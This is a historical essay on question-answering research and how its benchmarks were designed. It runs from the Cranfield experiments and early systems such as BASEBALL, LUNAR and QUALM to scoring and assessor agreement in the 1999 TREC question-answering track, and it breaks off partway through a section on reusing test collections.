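# A history of open-domain question answering and its benchmarks, from TREC and MCTest to neural reading comprehension

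## What a question-answering benchmark has to decide

Question answering systems respond to a question in ordinary language with an answer rather than a list of documents. Researchers have worked on them since about 1960. The systems draw on information retrieval (searching collections of documents) and natural language processing (using computers to handle human language). In "open-domain" question answering, the questions can be about any subject.

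An ordinary search engine returns documents and leaves the user to find the answer in them. A question-answering system has to find the answer itself, so small differences in wording matter. Hirschman and Gaizauskas (2001), in *Natural language question answering*, give the example of "Who killed Lee Harvey Oswald?" and "Who did Lee Harvey Oswald kill?", which most search engines of the time reduced to the same few words.

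A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a way of scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare their systems. Benchmarks have strongly shaped this field because people build systems to do well on them. Rodriguez (2021), in *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering*, cites a complaint from as early as 2000 that competitive evaluations improved systems but narrowed their builders' attention to whatever the organisers measured. What a benchmark's makers choose to measure therefore matters, and they make most of these choices before any system runs.

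### The decisions behind one question

"Where is the Taj Mahal?" can be either an information-seeking question or a test question, depending on who asks it. Someone planning a trip might type it into a search box without knowing the answer, while a teacher who knows the answer might put it to a class.

People who don't know the answer ask vague questions, misspell names and sometimes start from a false belief, as in "when did Raphael paint the Mona Lisa", an example from Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber's *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (2021). A writer of test questions can avoid these problems and choose how hard the questions are, but the writer's knowledge tends to show in the wording. The order of work affects this. With search logs, the question comes first and somebody then looks for an answer. A trivia writer often picks the answer first and builds a question around it. In many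 reading tests, the writer starts from a passage and can easily borrow its words.

A benchmark also has to decide where the system should look for answers. The system might have to search several years of newspapers, or it might get a single passage that contains the answer. Reading one given passage, which researchers call reading comprehension, is in some ways easier than the full task, because the system doesn't have to find the right text among millions or rule out similar but irrelevant texts. But Hirschman and Gaizauskas point out that a single passage offers less redundancy. A newspaper archive may mention "the Taj Mahal in Agra" dozens of times, and the system needs only one sentence that resembles the question. A passage may give the location only once and indirectly, saying that the emperor chose a site by the river at Agra and, two sentences later, that the mausoleum took many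 years to build. The system then has to connect the mausoleum with the site.

A question can also depend on a passage for its meaning. In SQuAD, a reading dataset from 2016, one question about a passage on Southern California asks for the name of the body of water to the east. The answer is the Colorado River, but nobody could tell that from the question alone. Language models have also made "closed-book" answering possible, in which the system consults no text and relies on what it learned in training.

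The makers of a benchmark have to decide whether every question will have an answer. If every question does, a system loses no marks by guessing. This was the case in the first two years of question answering at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The organisers used only questions with answers in the document collection, so the best strategy was always to submit a full list of guesses. Real users also ask about things the collection does not cover, and a confident wrong reply can be worse for them than no reply. If the makers of a benchmark include unanswerable questions, or subtract marks for errors, builders have to give their systems a way to judge when not to answer.

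The answer also needs a form. Rodriguez compares the usual ones:

- **Free text** is closest to how people talk and the hardest for a program to grade.
- **A span**, a continuous stretch of words cut from a document, limits the system to wording that the document happens to contain.
- **An entry from a fixed list** of people or places removes ambiguity, since each entry refers to one thing, but the list may lack the right one.
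- **Multiple choice** makes grading trivial. Somebody has to invent wrong options that look plausible, though, and with four options a blind guesser gets a quarter of the marks.

A benchmark also has to decide how to judge answers. Hirschman and Gaizauskas list six possible criteria: relevance, correctness, conciseness, completeness, coherence and justification. They conclude that the criteria must depend on the intended use. If the question is where the Taj Mahal is, "Agra" is correct and concise. "India" is also correct, but too broad to help someone buying a train ticket. A sentence that names the city, the state and the source of the information is more complete and better justified, but longer. People can still disagree once the criteria are set. Voorhees and Tice, in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, reported that TREC's assessors had legitimate differences of opinion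 about whether a response answered its question. The name Taj Mahal caused the judges some trouble because it also belonged to a casino in Atlantic City.

Human judges are also too slow to evaluate a system every time a programmer changes it. A program can instead compare the system's answers with an answer key. For short answers, Hirschman and Gaizauskas put the agreement between such programs and human assessors at 93 to 95 percent, which they thought good enough for development work.

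### Scores, baselines and held-back questions

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions a system gets right. When a system returns several items per question, one number is not enough. Suppose 8 of the 1,000 documents in a collection are relevant to the Taj Mahal question, and a search returns 10 documents, 6 of them relevant.

- **Precision** is the share of returned items that are relevant: 6/10 = 0.60.
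- **Recall** is the share of relevant items that the search returned: 6/8 = 0.75.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A search that returned all 1,000 documents would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.008. The ordinary average of those is about 0.50, but F1 is 0.016. Sanderson (2010) explains in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* that the general formula has a constant for weighting precision or recall more heavily, and F1 weights them equally. Later question-answering benchmarks apply the same formula to the individual words of an answer.

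A benchmark score means little without a baseline, a simple method whose score shows how much of the test a system can pass without sophistication. For the question "Who killed Lee Harvey Oswald?", an obvious baseline picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question. It cannot choose between "Ruby killed Oswald" and "Oswald killed Kennedy", since each shares two words with the question. If a benchmark contains few such cases, the baseline will do well, and beating it by a few points shows very little about a more complicated system.

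When systems learn from examples, benchmark makers usually split a benchmark into a training set for the systems to learn from and a test set that is held back. A system that has already seen the test questions with their answers can score well by repeating those answers.

### Cranfield: a fixed collection in place of users

The practice of testing on a fixed collection came from Cyril Cleverdon, who became librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, England, in 1946. Libraries were then receiving large numbers of wartime scientific reports, and specialists were arguing over how to index them. In *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, Cleverdon (1991) recalls that one side made extravagant claims, the other made absurd arguments, and there was no firm data. One attempt to get data had already failed. Two groups each indexed about 15,000 documents, ran their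 own searches, and met to compare results, but after two days they were still arguing about what the first question meant.

Cleverdon's first large experiment avoided that argument crudely. With a grant from the US National Science Foundation, the team indexed 18,000 aeronautics papers using four competing systems and collected 1,200 questions, each based on one of the papers. A search succeeded if it found that paper. All four indexes succeeded in roughly 74 to 82 percent of searches. Don Swanson at the University of Chicago made the sharpest criticism, objecting to questions that came from the documents themselves. Much the same objection applies to any reading test whose question writers could see the passage.

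For the second experiment, Cleverdon wanted every document judged against every question, so he needed a smaller collection. The team wrote to about 200 authors of recent papers. Each author phrased the problem their paper addressed as a question, then rated how relevant each of the paper's references was to that question on a scale of 1 to 5. Those references became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months checking the documents against the questions, and sent any that looked relevant to the question's author for a final decision. Cleverdon reports 279 questions, while Sanderson gives both 221 and 225. Even 221 questions would make more than 300,000 question-document pairs.

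The result was a test collection in the modern sense, made up of documents, questions, and relevance judgements that record which documents are relevant to each question. Anyone who has one can load the documents into a new system, run the questions and compute a score without involving users.

Cleverdon's figures also show why precision and recall are reported together. When a document had to share only one term with the question, searches found 95 percent of the relevant documents, but fewer than 1 percent of the documents they returned were relevant. Requiring four shared terms raised precision to 7.6 percent and cut recall to 38 percent. Single words taken from the documents also did better than phrases or controlled vocabularies, a result Cleverdon thought many people found too unexpected to believe. The finding made it respectable to search text by its own words, and most later question-answering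 systems begin with a search of that kind.

Relevance judgments are opinions, which is the obvious weakness of a test collection. Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton tested how much this matters using 1,268 abstracts and 48 queries, with relevance judged both by the people who wrote the queries and by independent subject experts. The judges often disagreed, yet three versions of a search engine ranked in the same order whichever judgments the researchers used. Cleverdon repeated the check on the Cranfield collection and got the same result. This is good evidence that researchers can use a test collection to tell which of two systems is better, but much weaker support for treating a score as an absolute measure. Accordingly, Voorhees (2002), in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, defines the Cranfield paradigm as the use of test collections to compare the *relative* effectiveness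 of systems.

It is less clear whether higher scores also mean happier users. Rodriguez writes that the Cranfield experiments demonstrated this, but in his own account Cleverdon reports recall and precision, and is rather sceptical about their value to users. He writes that researchers would count a rise in precision from 30 to 40 percent as a significant improvement, while someone doing an actual search would hardly notice it. He could also remember only four occasions in forty years on which a library user wanted everything on a subject. Most wanted a few relevant papers, whereas someone asking where the Taj Mahal is wants a single answer.

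The method makes three simplifying assumptions, which Rodriguez takes from Ellen Voorhees, who ran TREC's question-answering evaluations. They are that the relevance of one document does not depend on the others, that one set of judgements can represent all users, and that the judges have found every relevant document. All three are false in practice, and evaluations of short-answer questions make them too. The third causes the most visible problems there, because a system that answers "Uttar Pradesh" gets no credit if the answer key lists only "Agra".

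### Turing: questions as an examination

In 1950, Alan Turing, then at the University of Manchester, proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too ill-defined to settle. An interrogator questions an unseen party, which may be a person or a machine, and has to judge from the replies which it is. The interrogator uses the replies only as evidence about the respondent, not to learn the answers to the questions.

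The game is awkward to use as a benchmark because it has no list of questions and no answer key. The only score is the interrogator's verdict, so nobody can run it automatically to compare two versions of a program. Later researchers could still use the idea of questions as an exam. Rodriguez describes a workable version in which researchers choose something that people can do, write questions that require it, and see whether machines fail. Failure shows that an ability is missing, but success on one set of questions is much weaker evidence that the ability is present.

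The Winograd schema challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2011, shows how much care this can take. In one example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the question is what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The two questions are otherwise identical, so counting shared words does not help a program answer them.

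### One reading of the history: Cranfield and Manchester

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber argue that question answering descends mainly from these two projects, and that researchers run into problems when they confuse them. Work in the "Cranfield paradigm" aims to serve users, who know less than the system does. Work in what they call the "Manchester paradigm" tests the answerer, and the questioner usually knows the answer already. They chose the name mainly because of Turing, but add, half-jokingly, that the city's regiment wore a Sphinx as its symbol and that the television quiz *University Challenge* came from a Manchester studio.

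The distinction between serving users and testing understanding often makes no practical difference. Better document search, better answer extraction and tolerance of spelling mistakes help with both. The two goals differ in whether it matters how a system reaches its answer. Rodriguez gives the example "who discovered Hawking radiation?" A program that returns the person whose Wikipedia page shares the most words with the question will answer Stephen Hawking. That should satisfy a user, but it doesn't show an examiner whether the program can understand a question. Conversely, artificially tricky questions that no user would ask are valuable to an examiner but of little immediate use to a company running a search engine.

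The paper sorts 56 datasets by their main motive, 19 as Cranfield and 37 as Manchester. The Cranfield group includes all nine years of TREC question answering and Natural Questions, which Google built from real searches. The Manchester group includes SQuAD and MCTest, a set of children's stories with multiple-choice questions. The paper criticizes SQuAD because the paid crowd workers who wrote its questions knew the answers, as examiners do, but wrote quickly and without an examiner's care, leaving clues that systems could exploit.

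This account of the benchmarks' purposes is persuasive, but it oversimplifies their origins. Twenty years earlier, Hirschman and Gaizauskas traced the field to several other sources, including programs that answered questions from databases, conversational systems, and research on how people understand stories. The database programs served users but had no test collection, so they share Cranfield's purpose but not its method. Some of the labels are also debatable. TREC's 1999 test is classed as Cranfield, but many of its questions came from the participating research teams rather than from members of the public looking something up.

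## Question answering before shared tests, 1960–1998

The first question-answering programs had no shared benchmark. Each team picked a subject, hand-coded its vocabulary and facts, and then described what the program could do. This makes it easier to explain how these systems worked than how well they worked. LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks, is a partial exception.

### Questions as database queries

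BASEBALL, a program from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, dates from 1961. It read questions from punched cards and answered them from a database of one season of American League games, which held the month, day, place, teams and score of each game. As Green, Wolf and colleagues explain in *Baseball*, the program first turned a question into a "specification list" of attributes and values. "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became:

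- Place = ?
- Team = Red Sox
- Month = July
- Day = 7

The program then searched for games that matched the known values and read off the missing one.

To build the list, BASEBALL needed a dictionary that tied each word to the database. "Who" meant Team = ?, because the data contained no individual players. "Boston" could mean the place or the Red Sox, and a small routine used the context to choose between them. The dictionary gave no meaning to words such as "the", "did" and "play". The program could ignore "play" because every record in the database was a game.

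BASEBALL used grammar to answer questions like "Who beat the Yankees on July 4?" It found the subject and object of "beat", then marked the unknown team as the winner and the Yankees as the loser. Some questions took more than one search. To answer "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", the program listed the teams that played on each day, counted them, and then counted the days with eight.

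Questions to the program could not contain a dependent clause, the words "and", "or" or "not", or a superlative such as "highest", and they could not ask about winning streaks. Green and colleagues considered these limits temporary and calculated that the program could answer millions of questions even with them. That figure counts the questions that fit the notation, and they reported no trial with outside users. They hoped to reuse most of the code for another subject, such as voting records, but had not yet tried.

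Bobrow (1964), in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, was less optimistic, and thought that extending BASEBALL would take extensive reprogramming. He also noted that BASEBALL accepted only its questions in English, not its data. His own program at MIT, STUDENT, took both in English, in the form of school algebra problems. In one of them, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 percent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. The problem asks how many customers he gets. STUDENT broke the text into simple sentences and turned them into equations:

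- customers = 2 × (0.20 × advertisements)²
- advertisements = 45

The solution is 2 × 9² = 162. STUDENT had no information about customers or advertisements and treated phrases about them as names for unknown quantities. If the equations were not enough, it could use stored general facts, such as that distance equals speed times time, or ask the user for more information.

Bobrow chose a deliberately modest definition of understanding, under which a computer understands some part of English if it accepts sentences from that part and answers questions using the information in them. Later reading comprehension tests used much the same criterion, and STUDENT shows that a program may need little knowledge to meet it.

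### LUNAR and the 90 percent figure

In 1970 NASA had a large table of chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks, but geologists needed a programmer to retrieve data from it. NASA went to William Woods at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The resulting system, LUNAR, let geologists type questions such as "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" They did not have to know that the table listed aluminum as AL2O3 and had its own code for high-alkali rocks.

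Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, describes how LUNAR answered a question in three stages. A parser worked out the question's grammatical structure, a set of rules turned that structure into a small program, and LUNAR ran the program on the data. For the aluminum question, the program would find the right rocks, look up their aluminum figures and average them. Woods called this "procedural semantics", the idea that the meaning of a question is the procedure that would answer it. Because the grammar was separate from the database, he could reuse the approach on other subjects, and had already applied it to airline timetables. LUNAR still needed a lot of preparation, including a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a chemical table of 13,000 entries.

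The team demonstrated LUNAR at a lunar science conference in January 1971, for an hour or two a day over about three days. Geologists asked questions in their own words without any instructions on phrasing. The trial covered 111 requests, with these results:

| Result | Share of requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Understood and answered correctly | 78% | 87 |
| Failed through clerical errors, such as a wrong dictionary entry | 12% | 13 |
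| Failed through serious problems of grammar or interpretation | 10% | 11 |

Many later accounts give LUNAR's score as 90 percent. Hirschman and Gaizauskas, for instance, write that it answered 90 percent of the in-domain questions. That figure counts questions that failed because of clerical errors as successes. Johnson (1985), in *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, adds the two groups explicitly and explains that the team quickly corrected the errors. LUNAR answered 78 percent of the geologists' in-domain questions, and 90 percent is a reasonable estimate of what the repaired system could have done with the same questions.

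Even the lower figure depends on which questions were counted. The trial left out questions that the database did not cover, as well as comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. The geologists also knew roughly what such a database would contain. Johnson describes a psychology student who had to ask five questions before finding one that LUNAR could interpret. One of the failures was "What is the average weight of all your samples?" The grammar did not include "all your", the database had no weights, and LUNAR could not represent ownership.

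The geologists who tried LUNAR were real users with their own questions, which many later benchmarks lacked. But the trial happened only once, on one database, and no other system answered the same 111 requests. Woods himself wrote that LUNAR was never fully tested in operational use.

Database questions also differ from the questions people ask of a text collection. Hirschman and Gaizauskas point out that database questions often describe a complicated set, such as all the students who take both of two courses. A typical question for a text collection, such as "Where is the Taj Mahal?", asks for one fact about one named thing. Much of the skill in a system like LUNAR went into handling words such as "all" and "each", which matter little in questions of this type.

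### Early answers from text

In 1965 Robert Simmons, of the System Development Corporation in California, surveyed fifteen working English-language question-answering systems from the previous five years. He sorted them into four classes, one of which drew its answers from text rather than databases. He thought that database systems had already moved from initial research into early development, and that the hard problems ahead were measuring meaning, resolving ambiguity, translating English into formal languages and searching large structures.

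The Oracle, which A. V. Phillips wrote as a master's thesis at MIT in 1960, was one of the earliest systems to answer questions from text. It reduced both the question and each sentence of a text to a subject, a verb, an object, and a time and place if there were any. If the parts matched, the program printed the answer and the sentence it came from. If nothing matched, it declined to answer and printed "(THE ORACLE DOES NOT KNOW)". Bobrow noted that it had no synonyms, so it could not use "The teacher eats lunch at noon" to answer a question about what the teacher does at twelve o'clock. HOPL, an online history of programming languages, reprints Bobrow's description in its entry *The Oracle*.

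A more ambitious system had to find the sentence first. Simmons, Klein and McConlogue (1964), in *Indexing and dependency logic for answering english questions*, built an index of every content word in a text and used it to find promising sentences. The program then analysed the grammar of each one, to check whether the question's words, or synonyms for them, stood in the same relation to each other as in the question. Jurafsky, in *Question Answering*, illustrates the method with "What do worms eat?" and these candidates:

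- Worms eat grass.
- Grass is eaten by worms.
- Birds eat worms.
- Horses with worms eat grass.

All four mention worms and eating, so word overlap cannot separate them. The grammatical check keeps the first two, in which worms eat. Most later systems follow the same plan, with a quick search over a lot of text followed by closer analysis of a few sentences. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Speech and Language Processing*, date both of the field's main approaches, searching text and querying stored knowledge, to the early 1960s.

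### QUALM and the burnt hamburger

Wendy Lehnert's QUALM, from 1977, dealt with stories that do not state the answer to a question, so matching grammar was not enough. Lehnert worked with Roger Schank's theory of scripts, which are stored descriptions of familiar sequences of events, such as a customer entering a restaurant, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. According to Hirschman and Gaizauskas, Lehnert objected to treating question answering as a front end to a separate search. In QUALM, the context of the story affected both how the program interpreted the question and how it found the answer.

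The process went roughly as follows:

1. QUALM turned the story into "conceptual dependency" form, a notation for the meaning of events rather than the words that describe them.
2. It turned the question into the same form.
3. It put the question into one of thirteen categories, such as verification, request, enablement or causal antecedent (a question about what caused something).
4. It used the context to narrow down what the question was asking for.
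5. It searched its representation of the story for an answer, and if necessary reconstructed what a reader would have expected to happen.

The categories prevent answers that fit a question's wording but not its intent. "Do you know the time?" is phrased as a yes-or-no question but is a request. "How did John pass the exam?" calls for an explanation, so "a pen" is a wrong answer. "Who wasn't at the Math lecture today?" depends on context, since a literal answer would list most people in the world.

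In QUALM's best-known example, John orders a hamburger, but it is so burnt that he leaves the restaurant. The question is why John did not eat the hamburger. The story never says that he didn't, so there is no such fact to look up. A word-overlap search would probably return the sentence in which he orders it, which shares "John" and "hamburger" with the question but doesn't answer it. A human reader expects someone who orders food to eat it, and drops that expectation on learning that he left. QUALM had to rebuild the expectation from the restaurant script, find the event that broke it, and report that the hamburger was burnt.

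This is a convincing argument that matching text is not enough, but it does not show that Lehnert's solution would work widely. Somebody had to write the restaurant script before QUALM could use it, and a story about a court case or a shipwreck would need other scripts. Wermter and Lehnert (1990) later classed "conceptual" systems separately from database and logic-based ones, but all three kinds depended on people supplying knowledge in a form the program could use.

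### Finding answers without understanding the story

Other researchers tried to get useful answers with much less knowledge. In the 1970s John O'Connor experimented with searching scientific papers for "answer-passages", the sentences or short passages from which a reader could learn the answer. A person chose search words for each question, the computer returned passages that contained suitable combinations of them, and the reader worked out the answer. Hirschman and Gaizauskas describe the idea behind this work as shrinking the passages a search engine returns until it returns just the answer.

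Julian Kupiec's MURAX, from 1993, answered questions using an ordinary encyclopedia, which nobody had to convert into a database or write scripts for. The questions came from the board game Trivial Pursuit and had short answers, usually names. MURAX picked out the main phrases in a question and searched the encyclopedia for passages where they occurred close together, loosening the search if it found too few and tightening it if it found too many. The noun phrases in those passages became candidate answers, and MURAX looked for simple patterns that supported them. If a question asked for a French emperor, for example, a phrase like "Napoleon, the French emperor" would count in Napoleon's favour.

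FAQ Finder, a University of Chicago system from the mid-1990s, reused answers from the files of frequently asked questions that internet discussion groups had written, instead of extracting its own. The program chose a likely file, found the stored question closest to the user's, and returned its answer. It compared questions by their shared words and by how closely their words were related in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The method works well but can only answer questions that somebody has asked before.

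Boris Katz developed START at MIT and put it on the web in 1993. Hirschman and Gaizauskas explain that it turned sentences from web pages into triples of subject, relation and object, and stored them in an index. "Ruby killed Oswald" would become ⟨Ruby, kill, Oswald⟩. A question about who killed Oswald has a gap in the first position, while a question about whom Oswald killed has a gap in the third. START could therefore distinguish these questions, which ordinary search engines confused, provided that its parser could handle the sentence.

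### The Message Understanding Conferences

These projects had no common test. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of US government evaluations that ran from 1987 to 1998, gave researchers one for a related task, information extraction. The organisers gave every team the same texts and the same template to fill in. For a corporate takeover, the template might have slots for the buyer, the company it bought, the date and the price. The template was in effect a fixed list of questions to answer from new texts, whereas in question answering the collection of texts is fixed and the questions change.

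Scoring used precision and recall, counted over the entries of templates that people had filled in. Researchers could now run systems with completely different designs on the same test. According to Sundheim's *Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference (MUC-3)*, the series was based on the premise that task-based tests allow straightforward comparisons, and that researchers can then use what they know of each system's methods to judge which methods work.

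The conferences also made named-entity recognition a separate task, which meant finding the names of people, organisations and places in a text and labelling them by type. This proved very useful for question answering, because a system that matched "who" to the person type could discard every candidate that was not a person's name, with little further analysis. Hirschman and Gaizauskas report that by 2001 question-answering systems typically ran a named-entity recogniser on the documents they retrieved. Most used at least the MUC categories, and many added others, such as products or measurements.

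When the series ended in 1998, researchers who wanted to keep advancing language technology through open evaluations needed another. Hirschman and Gaizauskas count this among the conditions that made the TREC question-answering track possible the following year. TREC supplied the test collections and the experience of judging search results, and information extraction supplied much of the software for picking a name or a date out of a passage.

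### Why story understanding declined

Research on getting computers to understand stories declined during the 1980s and 1990s, although psychologists continued to study the subject. The usual explanation is that the field had no agreed way to evaluate its systems. Hirschman and Gaizauskas say this was "arguably" the reason but offer no evidence. They also had some stake in the idea, because Hirschman was the first author of the 1999 paper that revived reading tests for computers, which they present as the remedy.

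The timing fits fairly well with the idea that story understanding declined for lack of a shared test. Systems that read text did get one from 1987, but it scored them on filling in templates rather than explaining why John left the restaurant, so researchers who wanted comparable results had a good reason to work on extraction. However, database interfaces also had no common test for most of their history, and research on them continued through the 1970s and beyond. The effort of writing scripts by hand is at least as plausible an explanation. A shared test would not have reduced that effort, though it would have made the problem easier to see, since a system with a restaurant script would have done badly on stories about anything else.

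## The first TREC question-answering track, 1999–2000

In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a question-answering track to TREC-8, the eighth round of its TREC evaluations, giving question-answering researchers the shared test they had lacked. According to Prager's *Open-Domain Question–Answering* (2006), NIST wanted the people who built language-processing programs and the people who built search engines to work on the same problem. Language-processing programs were precise but slow, and researchers mostly used them on narrow subjects. Search engines could search gigabytes of text on any subject but returned whole documents.

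### The task and its questions

Each team received about 528,000 news and government documents and 200 questions. For each question, a system returned up to five responses, with the most likely first. Each response was a short piece of text with the identifier of the document that supported it. One version of the task limited responses to 50 bytes, or about eight words, and the other to 250 bytes, or a sentence or two. NIST used only questions that had an answer somewhere in the collection. It later dropped two and scored the other 198.

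Most of the questions were factoid questions, which ask for a simple fact that fits into a few words. Question 73, for example, was "Where is the Taj Mahal?" Others asked when the Jurassic period ended, how far Yaroslavl is from Moscow, and how Socrates died. Prager points out that nobody has formally defined "factoid", and the question about Socrates shows why, since either "hemlock" or several paragraphs could answer it.

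According to Voorhees and Tice, 127 of the 200 questions came from the participating teams and NIST staff, and 49 from the assessors, whom NIST employed to judge the responses. The other 24 came from the logs of FAQ Finder, a Chicago system that reused answers from files of frequently asked questions. Breck, Burger and colleagues (1999), who took part in the track, report in *Question Answering from Large Document Collections* that each team sent in ten questions, with suggested answers and a pointer to the document where it had found each answer.

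Many of the question writers had a document in front of them, which conveniently guaranteed that an answer existed but also influenced what they asked. One question asked where the merchant ship Lane Victory would berth, and mentioned that Merchant Marine veterans were converting it into a floating museum. Hardly anyone would ask that without having just read an article about the ship, and the wording gives a search engine half a dozen unusual words to match. Swanson had made the same objection to the first Cranfield experiment.

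### Mean reciprocal rank

NIST scored each system by its mean reciprocal rank. Each question earns one divided by the rank of the first correct response, or zero if none of the five responses is correct, and the system's score is the average over all questions. For example, a system that gives its first correct response at rank 1 for one question, at rank 3 for another, and not at all for a third scores (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.444.

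A question can therefore score only 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.2 or 0. Moving a correct answer from second place to first raises the score more than finding a missing one and ranking it fifth. A second correct answer adds nothing.

The average hides a lopsided distribution. Breck and colleagues, who worked at MITRE, a US research organisation, had a colleague score their 250-byte responses before the official results came out:

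| Rank of first correct response | Questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 |
| None correct | 94 |

The mean reciprocal rank is (60 + 16/2 + 14/3 + 7/4 + 9/5) / 200 = 0.381. The system ranked a correct answer first for 30 percent of the questions and found none for 47 percent, so the score does not mean that a correct answer usually came second or third, even though 1/0.381 is about 2.6. CL Research, a company that scored 0.281, made this mistake in NIST's *Proceedings* (1999), taking its score to mean that a correct sentence came fourth on average.

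### The answer-type pipeline

Most teams built some version of the same system. It worked out what type of thing the question asked for, retrieved documents, marked the names, dates and numbers in them, and returned one of the right type that appeared near the question's words. Abney, Collins and Singhal, in *Answer Extraction*, describe AT&T's version in enough detail to follow a question through it:

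1. **Classify the question.** "Who" called for a person, "where" for a location, "when" for a date and "how many" for a quantity. "What" and "which" are less informative, so the program looked at the noun that went with them. In "What is the largest city in Germany?" the noun is "city", which a partly hand-written word list connected with locations.
2. **Find passages.** A search engine picked out promising documents and scored every group of three consecutive sentences. Each sentence earned points for the words it shared with the question, with more for rare words and a bonus for shared pairs of words. The passage's score was half the middle sentence's points plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The best 50 passages went on to the next step.
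3. **Mark the candidates.** Other programs labelled the people, places, organisations, dates and quantities in those passages.
4. **Rank them.** Candidates of the right type went above all others. Among these, each appearance in the top passage counted 10 points, and each appearance in another passage counted 1.

For "When did Nixon visit China?", the system looked for a date and correctly ranked 1972 first. If 1972 appeared once in the top passage and six times elsewhere, it would score 16 points, while 1969 would score 4 if it appeared four times in lower passages. Counting works because a large collection often repeats an answer, as happened with many of the TREC-8 answers. The program also had to recognise different forms of the same answer. It converted "11/9/99" and "November 9, 1999" to a single form, and treated "Michael Jackson" and "Jackson" as one person, though this rule occasionally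 merged two people with the same surname.

IBM varied the plan by labelling about 20 types of answer throughout the collection beforehand and indexing the labels as if they were words, so that a search for a "when" question could require passages containing a date. MITRE's system, Qanda, arranged its types in a hierarchy, so that it could accept another kind of location if it found no country. Breck and colleagues give the example of a question about which Arab country invaded Kuwait during the Bush administration. Iraq and Indonesia are both countries, and other passages describe each of them invading somewhere, but Iraq ranks higher because its passage shares more words with the question.

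No step in this pipeline checks that the passage states the answer. When asked "Who was the first American in space?", one TREC-8 system returned "Jerry Brown" instead of Alan Shepard. It had found an article whose writer mentioned that Pete Wilson became a senator by defeating Brown, and joked that people had called Brown the first American in space. Each step had worked as intended, because Brown was a person and his name appeared right beside the words of the question.

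The pipeline also depended on having the right answer types. Questions about people, locations, dates and quantities made up 67 percent of the test, and AT&T's system had a correct answer in its top five for 60 percent of them. It did so for only 15 percent of the remaining questions. It had no type for sums of money, and no type could have helped it answer why David Koresh, the leader of a sect under siege in Texas, asked the FBI for a word processor.

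Abney and colleagues traced the errors in a sample of 50 questions. The search did not retrieve the answer for 16 percent of the sample, and 18 percent needed an answer type that the system lacked. Errors in classifying the question or in extracting, classifying and ranking candidate answers together accounted for 14 percent. The sample is small and somewhat unrepresentative, since money questions made up a tenth of it but only 3 percent of the full test. Still, it suggests that better search and more answer types would have helped more than improving the other steps.

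### Scores, and why long answers were easier

According to NIST's *Overview*, the most accurate systems gave a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions, counting a question as answered if any of the five responses was right. Lasso, a system from Southern Methodist University in Texas, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.555 with short responses and 0.645 with long ones.

AT&T's entries show the effect of the length limit most clearly, because all three used the same search software:

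| AT&T entry | Limit | Correct answer in top five | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best passages | 250 bytes | 68% | 0.545 |
| Best sentences, trimmed | 50 bytes | 38.9% | 0.261 |
| Full pipeline, returning a name, date or number | 50 bytes | 46% | 0.356 |

A 250-byte response could include the whole sentence containing the answer, so the program did not need to identify which name in it was correct. A 50-byte response required the program to pick out the answer. NIST concluded that counting words shared with the question was good enough for the long responses but inadequate for the short ones. Assessors rejected responses that contained distracting information, which discouraged teams from filling 250 bytes with every name they could find.

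The full pipeline had a modest advantage over trimmed sentences, answering about 14 more of the 198 questions. Its responses averaged 10.5 bytes, well under the limit, but the scoring did not reward shorter responses.

### Three assessors for every question

The assessors followed a few rules in judging whether each response was correct. A numerical answer had to include its unit. Assessors accepted an answer if a document supported it, even when the document was wrong. Prager explains that for "Who is the Prime Minister of Japan?", they accepted anyone who held the office when the article appeared, unless the article said that he no longer did.

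The rules left a lot of room for sensible people to disagree about whether an answer was good enough. Prager asks, for example, whether a year is enough to answer when London's Docklands Light Railway was constructed, or whether the questioner wants a month or even a day.

Information extraction evaluations such as the Message Understanding Conferences scored systems against templates with a correct entry for each slot, so people had to settle any differences between annotators before the test began. Document retrieval researchers accepted that assessors would differ, as long as the ranking of systems stayed much the same. Voorhees and Tice used the new track to test whether the retrieval approach would work for judging answers.

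Three assessors independently judged the responses to each question. The measure of their agreement, called "overlap", was the number of responses that all three accepted divided by the number that at least one accepted. The mean overlap was 0.641, which shows substantial disagreement for questions that seem to have plain factual answers.

Voorhees and Tice then put together different sets of judgements from the three assessors' opinions, scored the systems with each set, and compared the resulting rankings. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of systems change places:

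tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs in a different order / all pairs)

The correlations between system rankings based on different assessors' judgments were near 0.96, which means that about 2 percent of system pairs swapped order. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so different assessors would reverse the order of roughly four.

As with Lesk and Salton's experiment on documents, the result supports comparisons between systems more than the scores themselves, since a stricter assessor would have lowered almost every system's score. The result also allowed NIST to use a single assessor per question the following year. NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* reports an average of 309 different responses to judge for each question, or more than 200,000 in total, so three assessors per question would have been very expensive.

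### Why nobody could reuse the collection

Researchers can easily reuse judgements of documents because each document has an identifier. If a new search engine returns a document that an assessor has already judged, a program can look up the judgement.

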